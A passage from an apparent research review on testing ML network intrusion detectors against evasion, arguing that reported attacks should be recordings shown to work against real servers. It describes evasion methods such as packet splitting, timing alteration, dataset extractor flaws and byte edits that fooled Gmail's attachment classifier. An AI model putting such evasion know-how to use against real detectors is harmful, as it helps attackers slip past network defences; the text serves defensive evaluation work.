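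The easiest sound way to build a defence is probably to train on altered features and use real objects only for the final test, as Tong and colleagues did with PDF files. Training may need hundreds of thousands of altered examples, but replaying a few hundred altered flows against a real server would be enough to reveal a failure as large as the one in the malware experiment.

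## Whether real attackers behave as these tests assume

Replaying altered attacks against a real server shows what a detector would miss if an attacker made those changes, but not whether any attacker would bother to make them. If intruders can get in by easier means, a company could harden its detector against rearranged packets and still have just as many break-ins as before. This objection applies equally to tests that use real packets and tests that only edit features.

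### What attackers have been caught doing

The best-known version of the objection comes from *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022). The team, which included staff from Meta and Norton, argued that attackers get past learned systems with guesswork and simple tricks, while researchers mostly study attacks that use a model's gradient.

As part of their evidence, they searched the AI Incident Database in August 2022, when it held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. The keyword "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. Two years earlier, the consultancy Gartner had predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial examples. The database shows no sign of attacks on that scale, although it contains only incidents that someone noticed and chose to report.

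They also examined a commercial detector of phishing pages, fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify 9,174 pages and passed them to human analysts. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that might have been built to evade it. The most common tricks were altering how the company's name was written (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping (20). Phishers have used such tricks against text-recognition software for decades.

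This is direct evidence of what some attackers do, but the sample probably leaves out the most successful attacks. A well-optimised attack would aim to make the detector confidently judge a page harmless, and such a page would never have reached an analyst. The researchers also couldn't be certain how an attacker had made a given page. In slides for a February 2023 talk, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients.

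The quoted practitioners think about the problem in terms of money. The head of AI at the security company Sophos said that the expensive part for a criminal is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious common marks, not optimising an adversarial example. Many more common attacks were already getting past detection, so Sophos saw little reason to prioritise adversarial examples.

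A 2021 competition shows how hard it is to measure attacker effort. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded completely. The winners needed 320 queries to the detectors and the third-placed contestant needed 608, so the winning attack took less effort by the usual measure. But the third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12, while the two winners made their last submission on day 42. The winners spent some of that time waiting to see how others did, so the 42 days overstate their work, but a query count alone would still leave out most of the human effort.

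None of this evidence concerns network traffic, but it suggests that a tester should ask how much time and expertise an attack takes compared with the alternatives. Few of the packet-level studies do this.

### The argument from access

The claim that test-time attacks on learned intrusion detectors are impractical dates from 2023. The current draft, *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026), sets out what an attacker would need at each step. Like Apruzzese and colleagues in 2021, elShehaby and Matrawy stress that outsiders can't access the detector's features or see its alerts. An attacker who alters packets instead has to keep the attack working and guess which features the detector uses.

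They found three routes in the literature that might still be practical, and a catch in each.

| Route | What makes it feasible | The catch |
|---|---|---|
| Changing traffic blindly | It needs no knowledge of the model | The changes may make the attack easier to detect |
| Inferring the detector's behaviour from outside signs, such as response times | It needs no access to alerts | The signs also vary with network load, and long observation risks discovery |
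| Practising on a substitute model | It needs no contact with the real detector | The published attack assumed access to half of the target's training data |

Most of this is reasoning about access, with no evidence from incidents, though a survey supports part of it. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work with AI what outsiders could reach in their systems. Only 4.1% reported the access that a white-box test-time attack requires, and 34.6% reported the access that a black-box attack requires. Another question was whether outsiders could query the model, and 48.1% said they couldn't. The survey covered AI systems of every kind, and intrusion detectors are probably less open than most. But unlike most AI systems, a detector takes input from anyone who can send traffic to the network, even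 if the sender can't see its output.

elShehaby and Matrawy's argument is weaker where it turns to packets. They state that existing attacks on traffic lack any check that the altered attack still works, but Homoliak and colleagues and Han and colleagues had both made that check. elShehaby and Matrawy also say that an attacker who changes packets faces all the difficulties of changing features. That is true of an attacker who starts from a target feature vector and looks for packets to match, but not of one who slows a connection down and hopes to evade detection, or who exploits a fault in reassembly.

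The draft also reports a retraining experiment, in which elShehaby and Matrawy trained three models on data from 2018 and attacked them using gradients. All three lost much of their accuracy. After one day's retraining, the day-old gradients no longer worked well, and accuracy recovered to over 90% even though the new training data contained no altered attacks. This is reasonable evidence that gradient information goes out of date. But the models had at most three days of data to learn from, so each retraining may have changed them more than it would change a detector that had been running for a year. The finding also doesn't apply to attacks that alter traffic without using gradients.

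In May 2026 the same two researchers went further in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026), calling simple blind changes the most practical attacks because they need no model knowledge or queries and are trivial to make. They support this with citations and the same reasoning about access. Their own experiments, on about 2,200 model configurations, used white-box gradient attacks on features, which they call highly unrealistic. They chose such a strong attacker deliberately, reasoning that any defence that withstood it would do even better against a weaker one.

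That inference doesn't hold for one of their main findings. The networks were most robust when they used ReLU, a function whose gradient is zero for negative inputs. elShehaby and Matrawy explain that these zeros hide the direction an attacker would need to follow. An attacker making blind changes doesn't use that direction, so hiding it doesn't protect against the threat elShehaby and Matrawy consider most practical.

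Blind changes are also less reliable than "trivially easy" suggests. In *When Adversarial Perturbations meet Concept Drift*, Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi (2024) found that some lowered the detection rate while others worked against the attacker, who can't tell which has happened without feedback.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) accepts that real attackers may not compute gradients, and considers one who tries random changes and keeps whichever works best. This attacker doesn't need to know the model's internals but does need to see its output, perhaps by buying a copy of the product.

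### Where this leaves the packet taxonomy

If attackers rely on expertise and have no access to the model, the 1998 taxonomy looks more realistic than most later tests. The techniques it lists require knowledge of protocols and the target host, and a gradient does not help an attacker choose among them.

The taxonomy also fits Apruzzese and colleagues' recommendation that threat models cover every component of a system, including whatever processes the input before the model. They praise an attack on image recognition that exploits the software that prepares the picture. The model correctly labels the picture it receives, but the preparation has changed it from the one the attacker sent. A reading failure in an intrusion detector works the same way. An attacker may also have to get past several components, since some detectors handle traffic that matches a known signature separately, without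 passing it to the model.

Criminals do seem to exploit differences of this kind in email. OECD's *Conversation Overflow Attacks Exploit AI Email Security* (2024) describes phishing emails whose hidden, harmless text influenced learned filters. This resembles insertion because the filter processes text that the recipient doesn't see.

It is much less clear how often intruders use packet-level evasion. The 2022 database search doesn't show this, because it covered failures of AI systems, and a victim might well record a reassembly fault as an ordinary software flaw. Incident records would undercount evasion in any case, since a successful evasion produces no alert. Traffic measurements could help, but there seem to be none for conflicting overlaps. The case for testing packet-level evasion therefore rests on demonstrated faults in current detectors, because the rate of use is unknown.

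The case against the taxonomy is that an attacker often doesn't need to hide anything in the packets. Someone who logs in with a stolen password sends the same kind of packets as the password's owner. They contain no attack string, and the flow may look normal until the intruder does something unusual. Rearranging the packets could only draw attention. A detector could pass every packet-level test and still miss this intruder, although the same is true of nearly any test that starts from recorded attacks.

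### Attacks missing from the training data

An intruder can also use a kind of attack that the model hasn't learned. Zaro measured how much this matters in a November 2026 study, mentioned earlier for its exact search for altered flows. The original plan was to use altered versions of known attacks as stand-ins for new ones, with a few unfamiliar attacks as a check. The alterations hardly affected detection, but the detectors missed most of the unfamiliar attacks, and this mismatch became the subject of the paper.

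The main experiment used a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a widely used collection of labelled traffic. Zaro trained four models on six attack families and set each model's threshold so that it flagged about 1% of harmless flows. The robustness score is the lowest detection rate under any of several feature-space attacks that stay within the limit described earlier. Zaro then retrained each model six times, leaving out one family each time, and measured how much of the missing family it detected. The table gives averages as percentages and includes results for a second collection from 2018.

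| Model | Altered known attacks, 2017 data | Families left out of training, 2017 data | Altered known attacks, 2018 data | Families left out of training, 2018 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7 | 76.2 | 99.8 | 83.3 |
| Boosted trees | 99.7 | 40.2 | 99.1 | 71.0 |
| Convolutional network | 90.9 | 25.8 | 96.3 | 28.5 |
| Transformer | 94.6 | 22.8 | Not run | Not run |

On the 2017 data, the gap ranges from 24 to 72 percentage points. The two tree models were equally robust but differed by 36 points on unfamiliar attacks, so their robustness scores could not be used to pick the better one. Two detectors trained only on harmless traffic caught 10.5% and 4.6% of the attack flows on average, although they might seem better suited to unfamiliar attacks.

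Detection rates differed widely between attack families, which the averages don't show. All four models caught every flow of the distributed floods when these were left out of the training data, probably because similar floods from single machines remained in it. When password guessing was left out, the random forest caught 57% and the other models at most 4%. Password guessing is one of the oldest attacks and was new only to these models, so an attacker may not need to invent a new attack to use one that a detector hasn't seen.

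The size of the gap depends on how much the tester lets the known attacks change. When Zaro raised the limit from 0.2 to 0.5, the convolutional network's detection rate for altered known attacks dropped to 18.7%, below its rate for families it had never seen. The higher limit lets one plus the value of a typical feature grow about fivefold. Splitting three packets into 30, as in the earlier example, is a larger change than that. For this model at least, rearranging a familiar attack could evade detection as effectively as switching to an unfamiliar one.

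Zaro doesn't claim that all the altered flows could exist. Between 74% and 93% of them broke arithmetic relations between features. Enforcing those relations left the conclusion unchanged but didn't guarantee that any packets could produce the flows. Zaro writes that "problem-space attack generation would be the stronger test". The study is good evidence that a robustness score shouldn't be used to predict how a detector will handle new attacks. It gives no reason to drop robustness tests, which Zaro would keep and report separately.

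### Testing before an attack is common

Defenders could reply that waiting for incidents means letting someone be harmed first. *Position* (2024), a proposal for recording AI security incidents, makes a similar point. It accepts that such incidents don't seem widespread yet and concludes that this is the ideal time to start collecting them.

On its own this reply proves too much, because it would justify testing for any attack that anyone can imagine. A cost estimate helps to narrow it down. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, compare an ordinary model with one hardened against attack, which usually makes more mistakes on normal inputs. Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy, $p$ the share of inputs that are adversarial, and $c_n$ and $c_a$ the costs of a normal error and of a successful attack. Leaving training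 costs aside, their equation implies that hardening breaks even when the loss of accuracy is

$$z = \frac{c_a\,pA}{c_n(1-p)+c_a\,p}.$$

If the two costs are equal, this reduces to $z = pA$. Suppose that 100 of a million daily flows are adversarial and the ordinary model is 95% accurate. The hardened model is then worth using only if it makes no more than 95 additional errors a day. If a successful attack costs a thousand times as much as a normal error, that limit rises to about 86,000. The answer depends almost entirely on the share of traffic that is adversarial and the relative cost of an attack, and few organisations know these numbers. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies don't need hardened models, but they allow for exceptions, particularly where attacks cost far more than ordinary mistakes.

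Their argument is about building hardened models, which they say can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation to train. Running a test takes much less computation, and a fault in reassembly may need only a software fix or a different setting. So it can make sense to test for an attack that is too unlikely to justify hardening the model.

Apruzzese and colleagues would probably accept much of this. They consider it appropriate for researchers to study attackers with perfect knowledge and reasonable for companies to deal with more common threats first. The disagreement is mostly about which tests should take priority.

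### If AI agents do the work

Several of these arguments assume that attacks take a lot of skilled human time. AI agents that write and run code weaken that assumption. The head of AI at Sophos said in 2022 that most of the work is in engineering a tool that produces varied attacks. If so, an agent that does the engineering removes much of that work. It could also shorten the delay of a day or more that made gradients outdated in the retraining experiment.

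There is little direct evidence of how much AI assistants have helped with attacks on intrusion detectors. Zaro acknowledges directing an AI research assistant that wrote and ran the experiment code. This let one person compare several attack procedures on four models, and a full run of the main experiment took 76 minutes. But the assistant had access to labelled data, the feature extractor's output and the models' scores, none of which an outside attacker would normally have.

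An AI agent reduces the effort of rehearsing an attack against a purchased copy of the detector, where a program can check automatically whether the attack worked and whether an alert appeared. Arguments from 2022 or 2023 that evasion takes attackers too much effort therefore need fresh evidence. An agent doesn't get an attacker into the administrator's alert console, so arguments that attackers lack the necessary access hold up better, at least for detectors that they can't buy or copy.

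Packet-level attacks might remain uncommon even if agents made them much easier. Agents can also write phishing emails and search for new software flaws, and attackers will still prefer whichever method takes the least effort. Rearranging packets would become more attractive relative to the alternatives only if agents reduced the effort it takes by a larger factor. This is possible because its results are easy to check automatically. Defenders benefit from that too, since an agent can help to build the test server, replay the traffic and compare what the server accepted with what the detector reported.

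## Realisable, replayable and live inputs as units of evaluation

A tester who calls an altered attack "real" may mean that such traffic could exist, that it is stored in a file, or that it worked against a server. These standards support different conclusions.

An altered input is realisable if some real input has the altered features and keeps the original function. Such an input only has to exist, so a tester can argue for realisability from protocol rules without building any packets.

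An input is replayable if a tester can store it and present it again with the same packets and the same result. Let $W(p)$ be the packet sequence that comes back after someone writes $p$ to a file and reads the file again. With $\varphi$ for feature extraction and $g$ for the classifier, as before, a replayable input needs at least

$$g(\varphi(W(p))) = g(\varphi(p)).$$

An input meets the live standard if the attack works against a target that responds. A fixed list of packets can't fully describe such an attack, because what the attacker's machine sends at each step depends on the replies so far.

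In the earlier example, the attacker split a flow of three packets into six. Six packets totalling 1,500 bytes can clearly exist, but the tester may not have them in a file, and a file may lose a detail that the attack depends on. Once the tester has a faithful file, a detector can read it any number of times, whether or not the server would still accept the attack.

The result of replaying an input also depends on the detector's state. Kitsune scores each packet against running statistics, so the same file can get different scores after a quiet minute and after a busy one. To reproduce a score from such a detector, the tester also has to replay the traffic that came before the input.

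### Replaying to a server and to a monitor

Each side of a TCP connection chooses its own starting sequence number. Suppose the server started at 5000 when the tester recorded the attack, and the client acknowledged 5001. When the tester replays the client's packets over a new connection, the server starts at 83000, but the recorded packets still acknowledge 5001 instead of 83001. The connection therefore never opens, and the attack doesn't reach the server.

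Tcpreplay is a set of programs for sending recorded packets. According to its documentation, the ordinary programs don't track the state of a TCP connection, so they can't form a valid session with a server. They send every packet as recorded, whether or not they get a reply. Another program in the set can hold a live session by rewriting sequence numbers, addresses and ports to fit the server's replies, but it handles only a single TCP connection.

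Replayed traffic may fail even with correct sequence numbers. For example, a web server might issue a new session code at login and expect it in every later request, while the recorded client sends the old one. Cui, Paxson and colleagues (2006) addressed this kind of problem in *Protocol-Independent Adaptive Replay of Application Dialog* with RolePlayer, which learns from example sessions and can then play either the client or the server against a live machine. They suggest using it to identify which versions of a system are vulnerable to a given attack, and to test defences.

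Adaptive replay of this kind meets the standard for live inputs but no longer guarantees identical packets. The difference is probably small for most flow features, but it could matter for a model such as YaTC, whose internal representation changed noticeably when Beltiukov and colleagues replaced the sequence numbers.

A passive monitor, by contrast, never replies, and it accepts a recording of both sides of a conversation. Suppose a tester edits the timestamps in a Slowloris recording so that the attacker stays silent for 40 seconds at a time. The real server would have closed those connections after 30 seconds, but the recording still contains the server's replies to the original, faster attack. The detector then reads a conversation that couldn't have taken place, so its failure to raise an alert doesn't show whether the attack works. Ennaji and colleagues' test on industrial devices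 has this weakness.

Ambiguous packets tie a recording even more closely to the host that received them, because the file holds that host's replies, and another host might have kept different bytes and returned an error.

A sensible compromise is to run each altered attack once against a real server, keep the packets and the server's log, and then replay the packets to each detector. Replay doesn't work for a device in the traffic path that drops or rewrites packets, because the device would have changed the exchange, or for an attacker who reacts to being blocked. Those cases need a live run every time.

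### Timing changes that disappeared on saving

In *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (July 2026), Bunzel and Siwakoti found that saving altered traffic could undo PANDA, a test-time attack published in 2024. PANDA turns a sequence of 235 packets into a greyscale image. Each row encodes one packet as 235 bits, which cover the time since the previous packet, the addresses, the ports and the length. Because the conversion is reversible, PANDA can apply FGSM to the image and then convert the result back into packets. It changes only the 32 columns that encode timing.

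The target was an autoencoder trained on normal traffic from household devices such as cameras and smart speakers. The altered images shifted the autoencoder's error as intended while they stayed in the computer's memory. After the researchers saved the traffic as a capture file and read it back, the error returned almost to its value for the unaltered attack. They explain that the file stores times in whole microseconds and that its timestamps have to move forward. If the attack lengthens a gap from 120 to 120.4 microseconds, the file stores it as 120.

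Rounding may not be the whole explanation. The attack moved each timing pixel by 0.5 and kept the result between 0 and 1. If the pixels start as 0 or 1, as the description implies, each one either stays the same or becomes exactly 0.5. A packet can't carry half a bit, so converting the image back means choosing 0 or 1 for every pixel the attack changed. If so, the altered image was already unrealisable before saving it exposed the problem.

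A file format with finer timestamps might preserve more of the effect, but it wouldn't help an attacker much, because delays on real networks usually vary by more than a microsecond. An attack that searches among packet sequences and re-extracts the features from each one should be less affected by this problem.

The finding also affects how to read the paper's two defences. The first looks for autoencoder errors concentrated in the timing columns, and it caught 99.7% of the altered windows (blocks of 235 packets). But Bunzel and Siwakoti tested it on images in memory, which a detector reading capture files would never receive. The second examines the timing bits directly, and it caught 98.6% when tested on saved files. Those files had already lost much of their ability to fool the original detector, so catching them adds less protection than it would if they had kept it. Bunzel and Siwakoti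 acknowledge that the loss limits the practical threat from PANDA in its current form. They still conclude that such attacks are feasible against realistic traffic, though their measurement makes that harder to accept.

### An extractor that misread TCP

Feature extraction can introduce errors even when the recording of a working attack is faithful, because the program that extracts the features can be wrong. The best-documented case is CICFlowMeter, which produced the features in CIC-IDS2017. Zaro used a corrected version of this dataset. The original release has more than 2.8 million flows from five days of simulated traffic.

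In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (2021), Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen reported from CICFlowMeter's source code that the tool ended a TCP flow at the first FIN, a flag meaning that the sender has no more data. A TCP connection closes only when both sides have sent a FIN, so the leftover packets, usually two, became a separate flow with the same label as the original. These leftover flows made up 25.9% of all flows in the dataset.

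The mistake resembles one from 1998, when SessionWall-3 stopped recording a connection at the first closing message. In both cases, the monitor and the hosts treated the connection as ending at different points. In CIC-IDS2017, ordinary connections caused this without an attacker arranging the packets to do so.

Suppose an attack uses one connection of 12 packets, with the first FIN in packet 10. The original tool splits it into a flow of ten packets and a flow of two. A detector that flags only the larger flow has caught the attack, but its detection rate is 50%. The split can also inflate the detection rate. Engelen and colleagues found that a random forest had learned to recognise the leftover flows by features such as header length, which came from the attack tools and were unrelated to what the attacks did.

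They also found that the tool didn't treat a reset as the end of a connection, and that after some timeouts it swapped the source and destination, which could give an attack flow a harmless label. The labels depended only on addresses and times, so many connections had attack labels even though the attacker had sent no data in them. The largest attack class, with about 230,000 flows, came from a flooding tool with a fault that made the flood ineffective. In effect, the dataset had no check that even its unaltered attacks worked.

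Engelen and colleagues repaired the tool, ran it on the original packet captures and relabelled the empty connections as "attempted" attacks. The table shows how the number of flows changed for three kinds of attack.

| Attack | Original release | After repairing the tool | After removing empty connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing on a file server | 7,934 | 3,984 | 3,973 |
| Password guessing on a website | 1,507 | 1,365 | 151 |
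| Botnet traffic | 1,956 | 2,208 | 738 |

The random forest's overall accuracy was 99% on every version, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. For botnet traffic, a score that combines the detection rate with the share of alerts that were correct rose from 0.60 to 0.99. Part of that gain probably came from an easier task, because the researchers counted the empty connections as harmless in this comparison.

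Later work found more errors. In *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) examined the same dataset and its 2018 successor. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* describes flaws in the labels and also in the packet capture, which a better extractor can't fix. According to *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), one group repaired CICFlowMeter and another rewrote it, so researchers now have more than one corrected dataset. Zaro used a corrected release but still removed 384,774 of its roughly 2.1 million flows, because they were exact duplicates or because the same features appeared under different labels.

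The repaired tool still differs from the meters that many networks use. *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024) points out that the tool lacks a standard active timeout, which closes the record of a long conversation at regular intervals even while packets keep arriving. With a one-minute active timeout, a steady ten-minute connection produces about ten records, instead of the single record it would produce if the meter waited for a period of silence.

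Whether a feature vector is realisable therefore depends on the extractor. The original CICFlowMeter produced the two-packet leftovers from ordinary connections, but the repaired version produces different vectors from the same connections. The eight arithmetic relations that Zaro checked hold for every unaltered flow because of how CICFlowMeter calculates its features, and another meter may define a rate or a duration differently. This is a strong reason to store packets as well as features. Engelen and colleagues could rebuild the dataset only because its creators had published the packet captures.

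### Apps, attachments and images

Other classifiers of real objects face the same three standards, but some of the standards are easier to meet than they are for traffic.

| Input | What storage can lose | What a live check has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Android app | Nothing | The app still does its malicious work on a phone |
| Email attachment | Nothing | The mail service delivers it and the recipient can open it |
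| Digital image | Changes smaller than one brightness level | The service accepts the uploaded image |
| Printed object in front of a camera | Every view except those the tester photographed | The effect lasts as the camera or the object moves |
| Network traffic | Fine timing, and replies other than those recorded | The server still does what the attacker wants |

Pierazzi and colleagues tested their attack using a collection of about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, 17,625 of them malicious. They took malicious apps that a classifier had detected and added code from harmless apps until the classifier's decision changed. They attacked DREBIN, which examines an app's code without running it, and a version of DREBIN that other researchers had hardened against such changes. Both classifiers labelled every successfully built variant harmless.

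The reported success rate covers only the apps that were successfully built. The researchers' software for combining the code failed on 10.5% to 26.7% of the apps, depending on the setting. If those failures count as unsuccessful attempts, the success rate is between 73.3% and 89.5%. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the failures to bugs in a research tool, so an attacker with better software might do better. But the tool failed more often in attacks on the hardened classifier, which required more changes, so the excluded apps weren't a random sample.

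The researchers confirmed that each variant installed and started on a simulated phone, which they describe as a smoke test. The added code never runs, so the app's behaviour should be unchanged. This fairly light check provides more evidence than a stored file alone, but it doesn't show that the malicious function works.

The experiment also showed that the number of changed features overstated how hard the hardened classifier was to fool. Attackers had to change more features than they did for the ordinary version, but the finished apps differed little from those that fooled the ordinary version in properties such as size, and building one usually took less than 100 seconds in either case.

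*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* studies a model that Gmail used to identify an attachment's type and choose a malware scanner for it. With Gmail's permission, the researchers altered files in seven common formats while keeping the formats valid, and they could make the model misidentify all seven. In a demonstration on the real service, they sent an altered malicious document to a second account they controlled, and it arrived.

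As a defence, Google's production model now scrambles its input with a secret key before classifying it, which makes it differ from the public copy that attackers could study. Before the change, altering 13 bytes was enough for an attack to succeed in 90% of cases. In tests of the new design, an attacker with large resources had to alter 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

The researchers checked that the malicious function survived in the files they demonstrated, but they did not check every format. Their live result also applies only to Gmail as it was when they tested it. Anyone who kept the altered files can still submit them to Gmail, but they probably won't get through any more, so their use now is to confirm that the fix still works.

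Attackers can set each pixel of a digital image separately, which keeps the gap between problem space and feature space small, so Pierazzi and colleagues list no side-effect features for attacks on images. The remaining difficulty is that an ordinary image file stores brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255. A change of 0.3 is lost to rounding when the image is saved, much as a fraction of a microsecond is lost in a capture file.

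Rescaling can remove larger changes. Suppose an attack changes the four pixels in a two-by-two block by +8, −8, +8 and −8, and the recognition software shrinks the image by averaging each block. The changes cancel, so the model receives the original average. Compression can also remove fine patterns. Some attacks exploit these steps, so a tester who leaves them out may miss an attack as well as overstate one.

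Printing separates the two spaces much further. The attacker can use only colours that a printer can produce, and the image the camera captures also depends on lighting, angle and distance. One well-known attack used printed eyeglass frames to fool face recognition, but according to Pierazzi and colleagues, it wasn't robust to particular lighting or camera distances.

Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, reached similar conclusions by examining deployed systems with millions of users. In many of these systems, the attacker couldn't edit pixels and had to place or project something in front of the camera, which took far more effort. In video, the model's predictions for such objects varied widely from frame to frame, and in some frames the attack had no effect. A tester who saves the best frame can replay the attack from it, but the same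 object may fail to fool the model a fraction of a second later.

### Arguments for replayable tests

The proposal is that robustness tests for classifiers of live inputs should count realisable, replayable changes to those inputs instead of altered feature vectors. As with the packet taxonomy, the main advantage is that the features come from real traffic. The test also includes the feature extractor, so errors like those in CICFlowMeter can affect the result as they would in use.

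Real packets also make results easier to compare, since a feature vector works only with models that use the same features from the same version of the extractor. But sharing a set of packets doesn't guarantee that results are comparable. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) found that researchers who all cited CIC-IDS2017 had merged some classes and sampled from or dropped others, so they had tested on different data.

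Replayable inputs also suit regression testing, in which developers rerun old tests after each change to check that nothing has broken. A vendor can keep every recording that a detector once missed and replay it after an update. This can reveal changes in the detector, but not in the hosts. A detector that misreads fragments sent to current Windows systems would still pass a suite recorded against those of 2005, so testers need to repeat the live runs when operating systems change.

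Retraining a learned detector can change its results by chance. Zaro trained a transformer five times without any botnet traffic, each time with a different random sample of the other data. It detected 88.2% of the botnet flows in one run and none in the other four. The test had only 221 botnet flows, but differences that large are a reason to run a regression suite on several retrained copies before attributing a change in results to a change in the design.

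### Objections to replayable tests

The most obvious objection is the time and work required. Pierazzi and colleagues needed about a month to run all their configurations, including some overhead from the prototype, so they tried only one split of the data. Zaro's main experiment on feature vectors took 76 minutes. The tasks differ, so the ratio means little, but the gap is large enough to affect which experiments people attempt. Live tests on traffic also require someone to maintain vulnerable servers. Replay reduces the work by reusing each live run to test many detectors.

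A more serious problem is that developers can train a detector to pass a fixed suite. In the Gmail study, the researchers trained the model on files with up to a set number of altered bytes. The model resisted changes of that size, but attacks that altered more bytes succeeded almost every time. Raising the limit to 15 bytes reduced accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to below 90%. Evtimov and colleagues point out that a fixed benchmark assumes an attacker with fixed abilities, and that attackers who knew how a defence worked have repeatedly beaten defences with high benchmark scores.

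A model can also learn to recognise traces of the tools that produced a suite, as happened with the artefacts in CIC-IDS2017. Organisers can reduce this problem by withholding some recordings and making new ones for each round from the same families of changes, but they then lose some of the exact repeatability that made recordings attractive.

Finally, a set of recordings can miss the worst case. If a detector catches all of 200 altered attacks, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that it would miss less than about 1.5% of others made in the same way. But an attacker doesn't choose attacks at random and needs only one that works. An exact search over feature vectors can rule out every change within a given range, which no collection of recordings can do. Zaro's exact search established that, for at least 99.8% of the attack flows tested, no change within the 0.2 limit could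 hide the flow from the random forest. Real traffic can fall outside that limit, however.

The objections apply more to how testers search for weaknesses than to how they report them, and feature vectors remain useful for that search. When a tester reports that an attacker can get past a detector, the evidence should be a recording of an attack that worked against a named host. This standard is practical because it applies only to the cases behind the reported result, not to every vector tried during the search.

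### What a test record should state

A later tester who has only the capture file must guess most of what determined the result. The failures described above suggest five items that should accompany the file.

| Item | What to state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Transformation family | The kind of change, the range tried, and whether it creates ambiguity | Nobody can make fresh examples, so detectors learn the old ones |
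| Target host | The operating system and server versions, and any firewall or memory limits that affect reassembly | Another host may keep different bytes and receive no attack |
| Preprocessing | Devices on the path, the capture point, timestamp precision, and the extractor's version and timeouts | The same packets may produce different features |
| Functional check | What the target did, and how many variants failed or were left out | Attacks that never worked may count as misses |
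| Detector result | The model version, training data, threshold, false alarm rate, unit counted, and the scores before and after the change | A different threshold or unit may look like a change in robustness |

The false alarm rate should come from traffic recorded at about the same time as the test. When Zaro set thresholds for a 1% rate on earlier traffic, the rate on later traffic was 1.4% to 1.6%. If a detector keeps running statistics, the record should also include the traffic that preceded the attack.

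The number of discarded variants can change the reported evasion rate. Suppose a tester starts with attacks that the detector flags and tries to build 200 altered versions. The tester's software fails on 20, another 30 no longer work on the server, and the detector misses 60 of the remaining 150. The detector has missed 40% of the working attacks, which is the figure an operator needs. An attacker would have succeeded in 30% of the 200 attempts, or in 33% (60 of 180) if the software failures are excluded as bugs that a better programmer could fix. Readers can calculate all three rates from the counts, but not from a single percentage.
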